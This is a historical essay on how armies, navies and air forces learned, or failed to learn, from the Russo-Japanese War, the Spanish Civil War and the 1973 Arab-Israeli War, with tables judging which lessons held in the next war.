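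The First World War confirmed the value of big guns. In December 1914 two fast British battle cruisers with 12-inch guns caught and sank two German armoured cruisers off the Falkland Islands. At Jutland in 1916 the fleets opened fire at about 15,000 yards, beyond the useful range of most medium guns. But Mahan had a point about what ships gave up for speed. Three British battle cruisers, designed with less armour to make them faster, blew up at Jutland.

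### The US Navy and the concentrated fleet

Mahan lost the argument over ship design, but the war strengthened his larger doctrine. According to Yang's review of Sterling, the US Navy believed the war had validated Mahan's idea that concentrated capital ships win fleet battles. The Japanese had never let American naval officers near the waters off Port Arthur, where mines and torpedoes did much of their damage, so the Americans had to rely on Japanese liaison officers and other countries' attachés. They had a spectacular gun battle to study but little direct evidence about the months of blockade before it, and this poor access reinforced what they already believed. Mahan later used Tsushima to illustrate concentration in *Naval Strategy*.

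The First World War only partly bore this out. Britain's concentrated fleet confined Germany's to the North Sea, but no battle between them decided the war at sea. The greatest danger to the Allies came from submarines attacking merchant ships. After the United States entered the war in April 1917, its senior admirals hesitated for eight months before sending battleships to join the British (Naval War College Review, 2023). The Allies most urgently needed destroyers to protect convoys, and William Sims, an American officer in London, pressed for them.

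### Torpedoes, mines and bad shells

In June 1905, Mahan concluded that Togo had not used torpedoes until guns had broken up the Russian line (The Spectator, 1905). He still ranked the torpedo below the gun. Brown's figures support him. The Japanese fired about 350 torpedoes in the war and scored roughly ten hits, or 3 per cent. In the opening attack on Port Arthur, Japanese destroyers fired 19 torpedoes at unprepared ships at anchor and scored three hits. On the night of 10 August, all 74 torpedoes fired at a retreating fleet missed. Another 124 fired at the moored battleship Sevastopol scored one direct hit. Only three or four hits in the war were on ships under way, so the torpedo's record looked much like the ram's.

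Unlike the ram, the torpedo improved. Heaters increased its range, gyroscopes kept it straight, and submarines could carry it close to a target unseen. On 22 September 1914 a single German submarine sank three British armoured cruisers in about an hour and a half. The low opinion of the torpedo was accurate for 1905, but it was a poor forecast because both the weapon and the vessel that carried it changed.

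Mines were already deadly in 1904. Japan lost two of its six battleships to them in one day, and a mine killed Admiral Makarov, Russia's ablest naval commander. The Royal Navy responded by converting thirteen gunboats for minesweeping from 1908, and by 1913 it had gear in store for 82 trawlers. It prepared less thoroughly for laying mines, ordering 10,000 of a type that proved almost useless and having only 4,000 by 1914. Brown judges that the navy learned the lesson but underestimated the scale of the threat. On 18 March 1915 mines sank three British and French battleships as they tried to force the Dardanelles. The Allies then decided to land troops under Hamilton, whose infantry failed to get past the Ottoman trenches in eight months.

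The Royal Navy did not learn from the weakness of Japanese shells against armour. The shells tended to burst on first contact, and probably none pierced armour six inches thick or more. British shells had the same weakness, with a similarly sensitive filling and fuses that went off too early. Nobody noticed, partly because British testers usually fired unfused shells at armour plate, and partly because so many Russian ships had burned and sunk anyway. At Jutland many British shells broke up or burst on German armour without piercing it.

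### The record for 1904–05

| Lesson | Level | Holder | Next war, 1914–18 | Verdict | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determined infantry can carry entrenched positions | Method of use | Hamilton, Kiggell and most European staffs | Unsupported attacks failed at enormous cost | Failed | Misread evidence: heavy guns and open flanks had won Japan's battles |
| Infantry must spread out under fire | Method of use | Tulloch, Hart Synnot, Gerard, Holman; conservative officers resisted | Armies had to relearn it | Transferred | Sound observation, and a missed lesson for much of the British army |
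| Heavy guns firing indirectly can break fortifications | Method of use | Japanese practice at Port Arthur; European armies took it up unevenly | Held at Liège and afterwards | Transferred | The same weapons faced similar defences |
| Cavalry can still charge, given good riders and ground | Method of use | Most British observers | Failed in France and Belgium; sometimes worked in Palestine | Partly | Misread evidence about modern fire |
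| Heavy guns at long range will decide fleet actions | Particular weapon | Fisher, Jellicoe, Sims | Held at the Falklands and Jutland | Transferred | Target practice supported it as well as the war |
| Medium guns matter more than heavy ones | Particular weapon | Mahan | Counted for little between capital ships | Failed | Misleading evidence: short range and defective shells at Tsushima |
| Concentrated battle fleets decide wars at sea | Effect on how wars go | Mahan and the US Navy | Contained the German fleet; did not stop submarines | Partly | Poor access, then a later change |
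| The torpedo is a minor weapon | Particular weapon | Mahan | Submarines sank warships and thousands of merchant ships | Failed | Later change: better torpedoes and submarines |
| Mines can sink battleships, so navies need sweepers | Family of technology | Royal Navy | Held, on a larger scale than expected | Transferred | Clear evidence and prompt action |
| Armour-piercing shells may burst too early | Particular weapon | Almost nobody | British shells failed at Jutland | Transferred | Missed lesson: unrealistic tests hid the fault |

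## The Spanish Civil War and the Second World War

The civil war between Spain's Republican government and General Franco's Nationalists ended on 1 April 1939, and Germany invaded Poland on 1 September. Armies therefore had five months to prepare for the next war, compared with almost nine years after the Russo-Japanese War. Some of the same machines fought in both Spain and the Second World War. German tank regiments relied on the Panzer I until 1940, and the Red Army still had T-26s in 1942. Lessons from Spain had little time to go out of date, so later inventions explain fewer of the failures than they do for Lissa or Tsushima.

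Of the seven cases, this one comes closest to a controlled comparison, because six powers studied the same war. Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union fought in it, while Britain, France and the United States watched. By Rehman's figures, more than 80,000 Italian soldiers served in Spain, against 17,000 to 19,000 Germans and 2,000 to 3,000 Soviet personnel. Italy still learned least, so access to the fighting cannot explain why some powers learned more than others. The comparison is loose because the six powers expected different wars. Germany meant to attack its neighbours overland, while Britain hoped not to send an army to the Continent at all.

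### Tanks against guns

The tanks in Spain had thin armour, at most 15 mm on the Panzer I and the T-26 and about 13 mm on the Italian L3, a two-man vehicle without a turret. American attachés heard that an 8 mm machine-gun bullet could go through the Panzer I, according to Juntunen's study of their reports. The T-26 was the strongest of the three because of its 45 mm cannon, but the German 37 mm anti-tank gun could stop it. Moroccan soldiers in Franco's army also set fire to the rubber on its running gear with petrol tied to hand grenades. By October 1938 the Nationalists had added forty-one captured Soviet tanks to their army.

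Republican tanks attacked without proper infantry support at Seseña in October 1936 and at Fuentes de Ebro a year later, and took heavy losses both times. At Guadalajara in March 1937 an Italian motorised force bogged down on waterlogged ground. Aircraft flown mostly by Soviet pilots bombed its supply lines and reserves, and Republican counter-attacks drove it back.

These defeats could mean that the tank was a weak weapon, or only that it was weak when it fought alone. Some of the evidence favoured the second explanation. Colonel Fuqua obtained Nationalist notes, captured by Republican troops at Brunete, which concluded that "tanks operating alone are doomed to disaster". The US Army had no troops in Spain, but Lieutenant Colonel Busbee of its Military Intelligence Division later came close to the German conclusion. He listed six reasons for the tanks' failure, including the small numbers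 in each attack, the lack of infantry and artillery support, poor maintenance and the decision to send tanks against villages and strongholds.

Germany had formed its first panzer divisions in 1935, so the war in Spain confirmed an idea the Germans already had. The German army tied its tanks more closely to infantry, artillery and anti-tank guns, and sped up work on the heavier Panzer III and IV. The British War Office noticed that unsupported tanks were vulnerable, but it concluded that tanks had limited use in attack and did not develop the radio networks and training that would have supported them.

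French attachés also reported the lack of radios. But their army planned for the "methodical battle", in which senior commanders controlled each step of an advance, and it treated rapid tank attacks in Spain as peculiar to civil war. In the United States the infantry and cavalry kept control of the tanks until July 1940, when the army created an armoured force after seeing France fall.

The campaign of May 1940 tested both readings. About 60 per cent of Germany's roughly 2,400 tanks were still light Panzer Is and IIs. France had at least as many tanks, and many of them had thicker armour and better guns. At Sedan on 13 May, German infantry and engineers crossed the river Meuse in rubber boats under cover of a massive air attack, and the tanks followed over a bridge the engineers built that night. Every army had learned from Spain that light tanks were too weak, and the French had acted on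 this more fully than the Germans, but how the tanks were used mattered more than how strong they were.

The lesson about combined arms held in later campaigns too, so luck in a single campaign is less likely to explain it. In June 1941 British tanks attacked German guns at Halfaya Pass in Egypt after their supporting artillery got stuck in the sand, and the Germans destroyed nearly a whole squadron. By 1943 all the main Allied armies fought with combined arms.

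Germany drew one false lesson about a weapon. Its 37 mm anti-tank gun had worked so well against the T-26 in Spain that the army still relied on it in 1940, when its shells bounced off British Matilda tanks at Arras. The gun failed again a year later against the Soviet T-34, and German soldiers nicknamed it the door-knocker. To stop these tanks, the Germans had to use the 88 mm anti-aircraft gun, which they had also tried out in Spain.

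The lessons observers drew from Spain depended heavily on when they were there. Searle compares two men who fought for the Republic. Tom Wintringham, a British Communist, went home wounded in November 1937, while Ferdinand Miksche, a Czechoslovak officer, stayed until March 1939. Wintringham judged tanks a failure, and in October 1939 he predicted that determined infantry could halt a German armoured breakthrough in the west. Miksche argued in his 1941 book *Blitzkrieg* that the first year in Spain had resembled the First World War, but that by 1938 attackers were infiltrating and driving deep in concentrated thrusts. Temperley, who thought the war favoured the defence, published his article in October 1937, so he and Wintringham both based their judgements on only the first half of the war.

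### Why the Red Army broke up its tank corps

Before the purges, Soviet officers had the most ambitious ideas about tanks. Marshal Tukhachevsky wanted large mechanised formations that would break through the enemy's front and advance far into the rear. Reports from Spain that scattered tanks achieved little should have strengthened his case. Stalin had him shot in June 1937, and the purge then destroyed the circle of officers around him. Veterans of Spain came home under suspicion because they had lived abroad. In November 1939 the army decided to disband its tank corps and distributed tanks to the infantry divisions.

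The purge may not have been the only cause of the decision, because officers could also cite Spain to support it. Dmitry Pavlov had commanded Soviet tank crews there and later ran the Red Army's armour directorate. Historians often blame him for telling Stalin that the war had shown large tank formations to be impractical. The tank corps had also moved slowly and run short of fuel when the Soviet Union occupied eastern Poland that September. But in August General Zhukov had used massed tanks to encircle a Japanese force at Khalkhin Gol in Mongolia. The purge had removed the people most likely to challenge a misreading of this mixed evidence.

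After France fell, the Red Army began rebuilding large mechanised corps. Most were short of tanks, radios or trained crews when Germany invaded in June 1941, and German forces destroyed many of them within weeks. Pavlov commanded the front that collapsed around Minsk, and Stalin had him shot in July. From 1942 the Soviet Union built tank armies, which fought much as Tukhachevsky had proposed.

The Soviet Union drew better lessons about tank design than about how to use tanks. It gave the T-34 the thick sloped armour and powerful gun that the T-26 had lacked. Engineers could propose thicker armour without defending the ideas of Marshal Tukhachevsky, who had been executed in 1937.

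### Fighters, escorts and armour plate

A fighter pilot in a tight group of three has to watch his leader to avoid a collision, so only the leader can search the sky properly. *Airpower in 20th Century* credits two German pilots in Spain, Günther Lützow and Werner Mölders, with developing a loose pair instead. The leader attacks while his wingman, flying well to one side, guards him from behind, and two pairs make a group of four. German pilots usually served nine to twelve months in Spain, then went home and taught what they had learned. The British still flew their fighters in threes in the summer of 1940 and lost pilots because of it. They had trained to attack unescorted bombers from Germany, and did not expect German fighters to have bases just across the Channel. By the middle of the war the British, American and Soviet air forces all flew in pairs and fours.

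Bombers in Spain usually had fighter escorts, and ground-attack aircraft sometimes had two fighters each. Armstrong's *Through a Glass Darkly* uses the Air Ministry's intelligence files to show that senior RAF officers discussed this practice and rejected it. In June 1937 Air Chief Marshal Dowding of Fighter Command argued that escorts made sense in Spain because distances were short, fighters were cheap and bombers were scarce. Courtney, the deputy chief of the air staff, had visited Berlin that January, where German officers told him that conditions in Spain were peculiar. He thought the whole idea of escorts was defective. Sholto Douglas, another senior officer, later wanted a fighter with a gun turret instead, but the RAF's turret fighter, the Defiant, was a failure.

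British planners expected bombers to defend themselves with power-driven turrets. On 18 December 1939 German fighters shot down about half of a force of 22 Wellingtons near Heligoland, and RAF heavy bombers soon flew mainly at night. American bombers also relied on their own guns, and the Americans lost 60 of 291 in an attack on Schweinfurt on 14 October 1943. They could sustain daylight raids deep into Germany only when long-range fighters escorted the bombers. Dowding was right that short distances had made escorting easy in Spain. The Messerschmitt 109's limited fuel had mattered much less there than in 1940, when it could spend only a few minutes over London.

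The RAF learned more about protecting its aircrew. Air Intelligence reported armour on Nationalist attack aircraft, and in October 1938 Dowding called armour and bulletproof windscreens fundamental for modern fighters. A year later every Hurricane and half the Spitfires had armour. German air units in Spain had also experimented with armour, but the Messerschmitt 109 received it only in August 1940, as a field modification. German bombers also kept their few hand-held machine guns, perhaps because they had outrun most of the fighters they met early in the war in Spain, and they suffered for it over Britain. The RAF probably found armour easier to accept than escorts because adopting escorts meant admitting that its bombers could not defend themselves alone.

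### Aircraft over the battlefield

Most flying in Spain supported the armies. Hugo Sperrle commanded the Condor Legion, the German force there, and Wolfram von Richthofen was his chief of staff. According to Global Strategy's *The Adaptability of the German Condor Legion in the Spanish Civil War*, both men regularly visited Spanish units at the front to watch air support and ask how well it was working. Richthofen later persuaded the German air force to create a specialised ground-attack force, which he led in Poland and France.

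In October 1937 British intelligence officers reported that low-flying attacks had shaken troops "out of all proportion" to the physical damage. In July 1939 they reported that Germany had developed a special type of aircraft for such attacks. The RAF's director of plans, John Slessor, nevertheless spent three years resisting the army's requests for more air support. He argued that aircraft could not replace artillery, and that attacks on troops in position worked only with local air superiority, little light anti-aircraft fire and careful control.

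The war bore out Slessor's conditions better than his policy. In May 1940 the German Stuka dive-bomber was devastating in France, where it had fighter cover, but in August it suffered such heavy losses over England that the Germans withdrew it from the battle. The RAF had no suitable aircraft when the army needed help. On 14 May it sent 71 bombers against the German bridges at Sedan and lost 40. Slessor had called the favourable conditions infrequent, but Germany created them repeatedly.

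The US Army Air Corps also thought it had little to learn from Spain. General "Hap" Arnold, its assistant chief, advised against drawing lessons because a civil war had given neither side reason to attempt strategic bombing (attacks on an enemy's industry and cities far from the front). Yang, reviewing Sterling, attributes the Air Corps's neglect of German close air support to its preoccupation with strategic bombing. In 1941 the United States still had no suitable attack aircraft.

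After Madrid and Guernica, the Soviet general Lapchinsky, once an admirer of strategic bombing, decided that it could work only when the enemy's army was already beaten. The Soviet Union disbanded its heavy bomber fleet, the only one in Europe, and built the armoured Il-2 ground-attack aircraft, which served it well after 1941. Soviet choices also depended on what the factories could make. *Limits of Learning* (2026) uses Russian military archives to study these industrial limits alongside combat experience.

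Italy tested both army support and city bombing in Spain but chose neither. General Valle, the air force's chief of staff, became convinced that supporting the army would win the war faster, but his opponents forced him to keep bombing cities. The Italian air force never had an effective close-support aircraft in the Second World War, and Valle later said that it had learned nothing from Spain.

Italy's army was no better at using its experience. In publications from Spain, it judged tanks with cannon superior to tanks with machine guns and recommended one cannon tank to protect every three light ones. Rehman blames this failure on rivalry between the services, the regime's desire for propaganda victories and the lack of a strong general staff that could turn such reports into new methods. In the winter of 1940–41, a much smaller British force captured about 130,000 Italian soldiers in Egypt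 and Libya.

### Guernica and the fear of the bomber

In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin warned that "the bomber will always get through". His warning reflected the theory of the Italian general Giulio Douhet, who expected fleets of bombers to wreck the enemy's main cities in the first days of a war and force a surrender. The fear was that bombers would reach their targets, that they would kill tens of thousands within days, and that the survivors would demand peace.

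On 26 April 1937 the Condor Legion, with some Italian aircraft, bombed the Basque town of Guernica and destroyed much of it. The Basque government announced 1,654 dead and 889 wounded, and newspapers in London and New York accepted the figures. Corum (1998), in *Inflated by Air*, tested the claim by dividing the dead by the weight of bombs. The attackers dropped 40 to 50 tons, so the claim implies about

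1,654 ÷ 40 ≈ 41 deaths per ton.

The firestorm raids on Hamburg in 1943 and Dresden in 1945 killed roughly 7 to 10 people per ton of bombs. Corum applied a generous rate of 7 to 12 to Guernica and estimated 300 to 400 dead. His method is crude, because a few tons on an unprepared town may kill more people per ton than thousands of tons on a city with shelters. Even so, it is hard to believe that the bombing of Guernica killed four times as many people per ton as the bombing of Dresden. Historians still dispute the number of dead. Franco's regime, which claimed that the Republicans had blown up the town, probably destroyed the records.

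The purpose of the raid is also disputed. Corum considers it a tactical attack on a bridge and road junction that retreating Basque troops needed. Airminded, a blog on the history of air war, objects that the bombers also dropped fragmentation bombs, which are meant to kill people and are little use against a bridge. Whatever the Germans intended, Guernica was a town of 5,000 to 7,000 people near the front, so the raid offered little evidence about whether bombers could destroy London.

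Officials had older figures with which to check the forecasts. The table divides deaths by tons, using the numbers that Corum collected.

| Forecast or campaign | Tons | Deaths | Deaths per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeppelin raids on Britain, 1915–16 | 175 | 500 | 2.9 |
| British raids on Germany, June–November 1918 | 543 | 797 | 1.5 |
| RAF planning formula, 1920s | – | – | 17 |
| J. B. S. Haldane, British scientist, forecast for London, 1938 | 400 | 8,000 | 20 |
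| German bombing of Britain, Second World War | 67,000 | 60,595 | 0.9 |
| British and American bombing of German cities | 542,554 | 422,000–500,000 | 0.8–0.9 |
| Conventional bombing of Japan, 1944–45 | 160,800 | 210,000 | 1.3 |

The forecasts were about twenty times too high. Japanese official estimates of the deaths in Japan are much higher, at 690,000, but that is still only 4.3 per ton. Shelters and the evacuation of children helped to reduce deaths, so part of the gap may exist because people acted on the forecasts. These measures can't explain the whole gap, because the raids of 1915–18 killed no more than three people per ton when people had far less protection. Britain planned 750,000 hospital beds for air-raid casualties and never needed more than 6,000.

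The war in Spain also provided evidence on the other two parts of the fear. Over Madrid in 1936–37, Republican fighters that received adequate warning made bombing much less effective, according to Rehman. Some British observers reported that Spanish civilians were bearing the raids better than anyone had expected, but the press preferred more dramatic accounts. By 1938 the military writer Basil Liddell Hart, who had predicted in the 1920s that bombing would quickly decide a war, accepted that it had not produced the expected results in Spain.

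The war in Spain did little to change the British Air Ministry's views on bombing. In 1937, when the Admiralty proposed a joint study of the air war there, an Air Ministry official suspected the Admiralty of wanting to show that the effects of bombing had been exaggerated. Victor Goddard, who headed the ministry's German intelligence section, gave monthly lectures on a hypothetical German campaign to destroy London, and recalled that he was not allowed to suggest any other use of the German air force. The air staff blamed the disappointing results in Spain on air forces that were too small and commanders who had wasted their chances, an explanation that could have excused any failure of bombing there.

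In 1938 the air minister, Lord Swinton, worried that the war in Spain was giving people the impression that bombing was inaccurate. That impression was correct. In 1941 a British study of aerial photographs found that only about one in three of the crews who claimed to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it.

Fear of bombing affected policy well before anyone could test whether it was justified. During the Munich crisis of September 1938 about a third of the people of Paris left the city, and the British and French governments, expecting their capitals to be bombed as Guernica had been, accepted Hitler's demands on Czechoslovakia. The future prime minister Harold Macmillan remembered thinking of air war "as people think of nuclear warfare today". Partly because of the same fear, governments also funded radar, fighters and shelters.

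In 1940 radar and Dowding's control system directed fighters onto the German bombers, and the Germans lost so many aircraft in daylight raids that they switched to night bombing. Most bombers did get through at night, but Londoners went on working. British and American bombers destroyed most large German cities by 1945, but this took years, and the German army fought on until Allied troops had occupied most of the country. Japan surrendered after the Soviet Union declared war on it and the United States dropped two atomic bombs, each far more powerful than the bombs that air planners of the 1930s had assumed.

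### Could a civil war teach anything?

Many British officers discounted this evidence because they thought Spain was the wrong kind of war. The military writer and retired major-general J. F. C. Fuller believed that a fight between mostly untrained men could teach little about tactics. Before the joint committee on the air war began work in 1937, the Admiralty warned that the fighting might not resemble a war between "first-class European powers", and Goddard, who chaired the committee, agreed that its reports should reflect this. Rehman sees the same temptation to dismiss a war as unique in some current writing on Ukraine.

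The committee was nevertheless a serious effort. It sorted information under 18 headings and 103 sub-headings, produced eight reports and, by Armstrong's estimate, used about a fifth of Air Intelligence's resources for two years. Armstrong wrote partly to answer Corum, who had called the RAF the air force least capable of learning. He shows that the RAF studied Spain closely but concedes that the study had no far-reaching results. The RAF also discarded good sources. After an Englishman who had served with Franco's air force wrote an accurate report on German and Italian aircraft, an intelligence chief asked whether it was of any use and added, "If not destroy".

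Part of the case against Spain as a guide to the next war was wrong. At Brunete in July 1937 the two sides assembled about 600 aircraft, and more than 200 sometimes fought at once. At sea, a small force of Nationalist aircraft flying from Majorca seriously damaged Republican ports and stopped shipping, yet the committee stressed in its report that neither side had first-class equipment. Cerdá (2026) concludes in *Let Sleeping Dogs Lie* that facing German airpower off Spain gave the Royal Navy uneven expectations of what aircraft would do in the next war. Off Crete in May 1941 German aircraft sank three British cruisers and six destroyers.

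The sceptics had a stronger case about the war as a whole. Spain gave no guidance on how long a war between industrial powers would last or who would win it, and even its own outcome surprised people. In November 1938 Major Edward Mahoney, a British officer reporting from Nationalist territory, wrote that the Republic could probably resist indefinitely if its supplies held out. The German ambassador had just reported that a military decision was unlikely in the foreseeable future. The Republic collapsed within five months. Lessons about formations, armour plate and unsupported tanks depended much less on who was fighting and why, and they remained valid in the Second World War.

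Searle objects that historians have oversimplified the war's part in military debate by treating it as a search for tactical and technical lessons. In Britain the search was political from the start. Fuller belonged to the British Union of Fascists and supported Franco. Liddell Hart wanted Britain to avoid sending an army to the Continent, and his interpretation of the war supported this. Many officers preferred to visit Franco's side, and attributed military failures to the Spanish national character. Searle concludes that studying the war mostly confirmed what people already believed.

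If he is right, Spain caused fewer of the decisions of the late 1930s than the phrase "lessons of Spain" suggests. The German panzer divisions, the French methodical battle and the RAF's faith in bombing all existed before the Spanish war began. But politics did not determine every conclusion, since Fuller, a Fascist, and Wintringham, a Communist, both doubted that tanks had proved themselves in Spain. Spain's influence is clearest in smaller changes that were new, such as the German fighter formation, the RAF's armour plate and the design of the T-34.

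### The record for Spain, country by country

| Country | Lesson | Level | Next war, 1939–45 | Verdict | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Tanks must fight in a team with infantry, guns and aircraft | Method of use | Held in 1940, and later for Germany's enemies | Transferred | Sound observation that fitted existing doctrine |
| Germany | Fighters should fly in loose pairs and fours | Method of use | Other air forces copied it | Transferred | Pilots tested it in combat and taught it at home |
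| Germany | The 37 mm gun will stop enemy tanks | Particular weapon | Failed against the Matilda and T-34 | Failed | Later change: thicker armour |
| Italy | Motorised columns need better tanks, coordination and supply | Method of use | The same faults reappeared in 1940–41 | Transferred | Missed lesson: reports led to no reform |
| Soviet Union | Tanks spread among the infantry achieve little | Method of use | Confirmed in 1941 | Transferred | Missed lesson: the purge silenced its advocates |
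| Soviet Union | Tanks need thicker armour and a stronger gun | Particular weapon | The T-34 outclassed German tanks in 1941 | Transferred | Clear evidence, and politically safe to act on |
| Britain | Bombing will quickly break a city's morale | Effect on how wars go | London held out, as did German cities | Failed | Misleading reports from Guernica, and misread evidence from elsewhere in Spain |
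| Britain | Fighters need armour plate | Particular weapon | Protected pilots in 1940 | Transferred | Clear evidence that left doctrine alone |
| Britain, United States | Bombers can do without fighter escorts | Method of use | Heavy losses in 1939 and 1943 | Failed | Misread evidence: both dismissed what Spain had shown |
| Britain, France | Anti-tank guns give the defender the advantage | Effect on how wars go | German armour broke through in 1940 | Failed | Misread evidence: they blamed the tank for how commanders had used it |
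| United States | Tanks must be heavier, massed and supported | Method of use | Held throughout | Transferred | Missed lesson until France fell |

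## The 1973 Arab-Israeli War and the wars of 1982 and 1991

After the Second World War, tanks and attack aircraft were the main weapons of attack on land, and few armies relied on them as heavily as Israel's. In June 1967 Israeli aircraft destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground in one morning, and Israeli tanks reached the Suez Canal within days. On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked to win back the land they had lost, Egypt across the canal and Syria on the Golan Heights. Their Soviet-made guided missiles stopped Israeli tanks and kept Israeli aircraft away from much of the front. Israel recovered, and by 24 October its troops had advanced towards Damascus and surrounded an Egyptian army. Foreign soldiers had to decide whether the first or last week of the war was the better guide to the next war.

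### What each side had taken from 1967

The CIA's declassified study *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975) traces much of the surprise to the 1967 war. Egypt and Syria decided that the Israeli air force had beaten them by itself, so they put most of their effort into stopping it. By 1973 Egypt had about 130 battalions of surface-to-air missiles and 2,750 anti-aircraft guns. The defeated air forces also built spare runways and more shelters than they had aircraft, according to *Airpower in 20th Century*, so Israel could not repeat its 1967 success.

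Israel decided its forces needed little change. It bought more than 270 American Phantom and Skyhawk jets and expected them to make up for its shortage of artillery. Its tank crews expected to charge infantry without help.

Both sides had misread the 1967 war. The CIA found that Israeli aircraft had destroyed few tanks that year, and that the Egyptian army collapsed largely because Israeli columns got behind its fixed defences. The Arab misreading did less harm, because strong air defences were useful whatever had caused the defeat.

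The Israeli navy had prepared better. After Egyptian boats sank its destroyer Elath with Styx missiles in October 1967, the navy switched to small, fast missile boats. Its own missile had only about half the range of the Styx, so the boats had to survive Styx fire before they were close enough to shoot back. Their crews learned to detect the enemy's radar, fire rockets full of metal strips to draw off the incoming missile, and steer straight at it to present a smaller target. In 1973 Arab boats fired about fifty Styx missiles and hit none of them.

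### Missiles against tanks

According to *Manifestations of the Egyptian Army's Actions in the US Army's 1976 Edition* (Tovy, 2018), Egypt's planners expected Israeli tanks to counterattack within two hours of the crossing, but Egyptian tanks could not join the battle for about sixteen hours. The planners therefore armed the leading infantry heavily with anti-tank weapons, including the short-range RPG-7 rocket launcher and the Sagger guided missile. The Sagger's operator steered it with a small joystick, through a wire that unwound behind the missile.

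Israel had 293 tanks in all of Sinai on 6 October, and about half were out of action within 36 hours. On 8 October an Israeli armoured battalion charged into an ambush and lost nearly all its tanks. By the next day Israel had sent about 700 tanks to the Sinai front, but only 300 were operational.

Israeli crews soon found the Sagger's weakness. It flew at roughly 120 metres per second, so a shot from 2,000 metres took

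2,000 ÷ 120 ≈ 17 seconds,

and the operator had to guide it all the way. Israeli units told one tank in each formation to watch for launches, so that the others could take cover. They also fired at the launch point, because an operator who ducked lost control of his missile. The best answer was to send infantry with the tanks. The infantry dealt with the missile crews, while the tanks dealt with enemy tanks and gave the infantry covering fire.

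Bolia's *Overreliance on Technology in Warfare* gives an example from the Golan front. On 12 October, 28 Israeli tanks attacked a hill called Tel Shams, and Syrian infantry with Sagger missiles knocked out all but two of the tanks. Israeli paratroopers took the hill the next day with four men wounded.

On 14 October the Egyptian army attacked eastwards with tanks and lost more than 200 of them in a day, mostly to Israeli tanks firing at long range. The CIA estimated that, over the whole war, enemy tanks destroyed at least 75 per cent of the Israeli tanks lost and 90 per cent of the Arab ones. Those shares understate the missile's effect, because Israeli tanks stopped charging missile crews after the first few days. This gave the missiles fewer chances to hit tanks, but keeping tanks at a distance was also useful. Even so, the figures show that missiles had not replaced tanks as the main killer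 of tanks.

### Missiles against aircraft

Israel lost 109 aircraft. Missiles and guns on the ground shot down 81 of them, while Arab fighters shot down only three. Large missile batteries accounted for 40 of the 81, guns for 31 and shoulder-fired missiles for four. The CIA could not attribute the other six to either missiles or guns. The Arab side lost about 515 aircraft, mostly in air combat.

Israel lost many aircraft for the size of its air force, but it also flew far more sorties (single flights by single aircraft) than in 1967. On the Egyptian front it lost 51 aircraft in about 8,400 sorties, a loss rate of 0.61 per cent, which was less than half the 1967 rate. The rate was about three times as high over the Golan, where the Syrians had come so close to Israeli towns that pilots had to fly into the thickest defences.

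Averages over the whole war hide a change of tactics. Until 9 October the Israelis tried to destroy the Egyptian bridges over the canal and lost 1.69 per cent of sorties. Then they gave up on the bridges, and the rate fell to 0.29 per cent. A pilot who flies 30 sorties at each rate has these chances of surviving:

(1 − 0.0169)³⁰ ≈ 60 per cent

(1 − 0.0029)³⁰ ≈ 92 per cent

The missiles had protected the bridges, so the fall does not necessarily mean that they failed. The CIA argued that an air defence exists to protect troops, and that shooting down aircraft is only a means to that end. Israeli pilots found they were reasonably safe above 10,000 feet, but they bombed much less accurately from there. They almost entirely gave up low attacks with napalm and cannon, and they could not circle over the battlefield looking for targets.

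The Israeli army eventually solved much of the air force's problem. Its troops crossed the canal on the night of 15 October and overran missile sites on the far bank, after which aircraft could support them. The Modern War Institute's *Penetrate Disintegrate and Exploit* (2024) still recommends this counteroffensive as a case study in breaking up air defences during an attack.

### Predictions that the tank and the attack aircraft were finished

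According to the CIA, the Sagger and the RPG-7, both anti-tank weapons, took on almost mythical proportions after the 1973 war. In 1976 the defence analyst Jeffrey Record published an article called "The October War: Burying the Blitzkrieg". Ezer Weizman, a former commander of the Israeli air force, said that the anti-aircraft missile had bent the aeroplane's wing.

The argument rested mainly on cost. If two soldiers could carry a weapon that destroyed a tank from two kilometres away, an attacker would run out of tanks long before the defender ran out of missiles. Aircraft cost even more, and pilots took years to train.

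October 1973 was a poor test of the tank and the aircraft. Israel sent tanks forward without infantry or enough artillery, which made them the easiest kind of target for anti-tank missile crews. The air force had planned to strike the anti-aircraft missile batteries before a war began, and Bolia notes that military intelligence had promised at least 48 hours' warning, which never came. In the first days over the canal, pilots hardly attacked the batteries because they had to try to stop the Egyptian crossing. The war therefore gave little evidence about how a prepared air force would fare against the same missiles.

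### How the US Army studied the war

In 1973 the US Army was leaving Vietnam, ending conscription and cutting its budget. In July it set up a Training and Doctrine Command under General William DePuy to run its schools and write its manuals. That autumn DePuy sent the army's chief of staff a list of his main concerns, which did not include doctrine, the agreed way of fighting.

The 1973 war made doctrine urgent for the US Army because the two sides together lost more tanks and artillery pieces than the army had stationed in Europe. The army sent Major General Donn Starry, who ran its school for tank crews at Fort Knox, to learn from the Israelis. A separate team visited the Middle East and in July 1974 reported on 162 issues. DePuy feared that such a long list would get lost in the bureaucracy, so he sent the chief of staff his own shorter conclusions.

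He wrote that modern weapons were so accurate at long range that exposed forces would not survive. Tanks would remain the decisive weapon but would have to move from cover to cover while other units fired at the enemy. Infantry would need armoured vehicles that could keep up with the tanks, and the army and air force would have to attack air defences together.

According to Yang's review of Sterling's book, observers disagreed about whether tank units needed a higher or lower ratio of combat troops to support troops. There was evidence for both views in the war. The opening battles went badly because there were too few tanks and guns at the front, but DePuy noted, in remarks quoted in Isegoria's *Lessons from the Arab-Israeli War* (2014), that the Israelis had put more tanks through repair than they owned when the war began. The army split its limited money between the two ideas for several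 years.

Erickson, an army major at the staff college, warned in *The '73 War* against applying tactical lessons from the Middle East to Central Europe without great care. A missile crew in Sinai could often see for two or three kilometres, but hills, woods and villages would block the view in much of West Germany.

### From the 1976 manual to AirLand Battle

DePuy published his conclusions in 1976 as a new edition of the army's main manual, *Operations*. He expected Soviet forces that outnumbered the Americans to attack West Germany with little warning, in a war too short for the United States to mobilise. The army therefore had to win the first battle. Commanders would shift units sideways to meet the main Soviet thrust and wear it down with long-range fire, an approach that became known as the Active Defense.

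Few officers were happy with the manual. General Alexander Haig, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, wrote to DePuy in September 1976 that it might encourage officers to defend for the sake of defending. Others objected that it reduced war to weapons and force ratios, neglected morale, and ignored wars outside Europe. It also offered little guidance for fighting the second and third waves of a Soviet attack. Starry, who had helped write it, faced this problem when he took command of a corps in West Germany.

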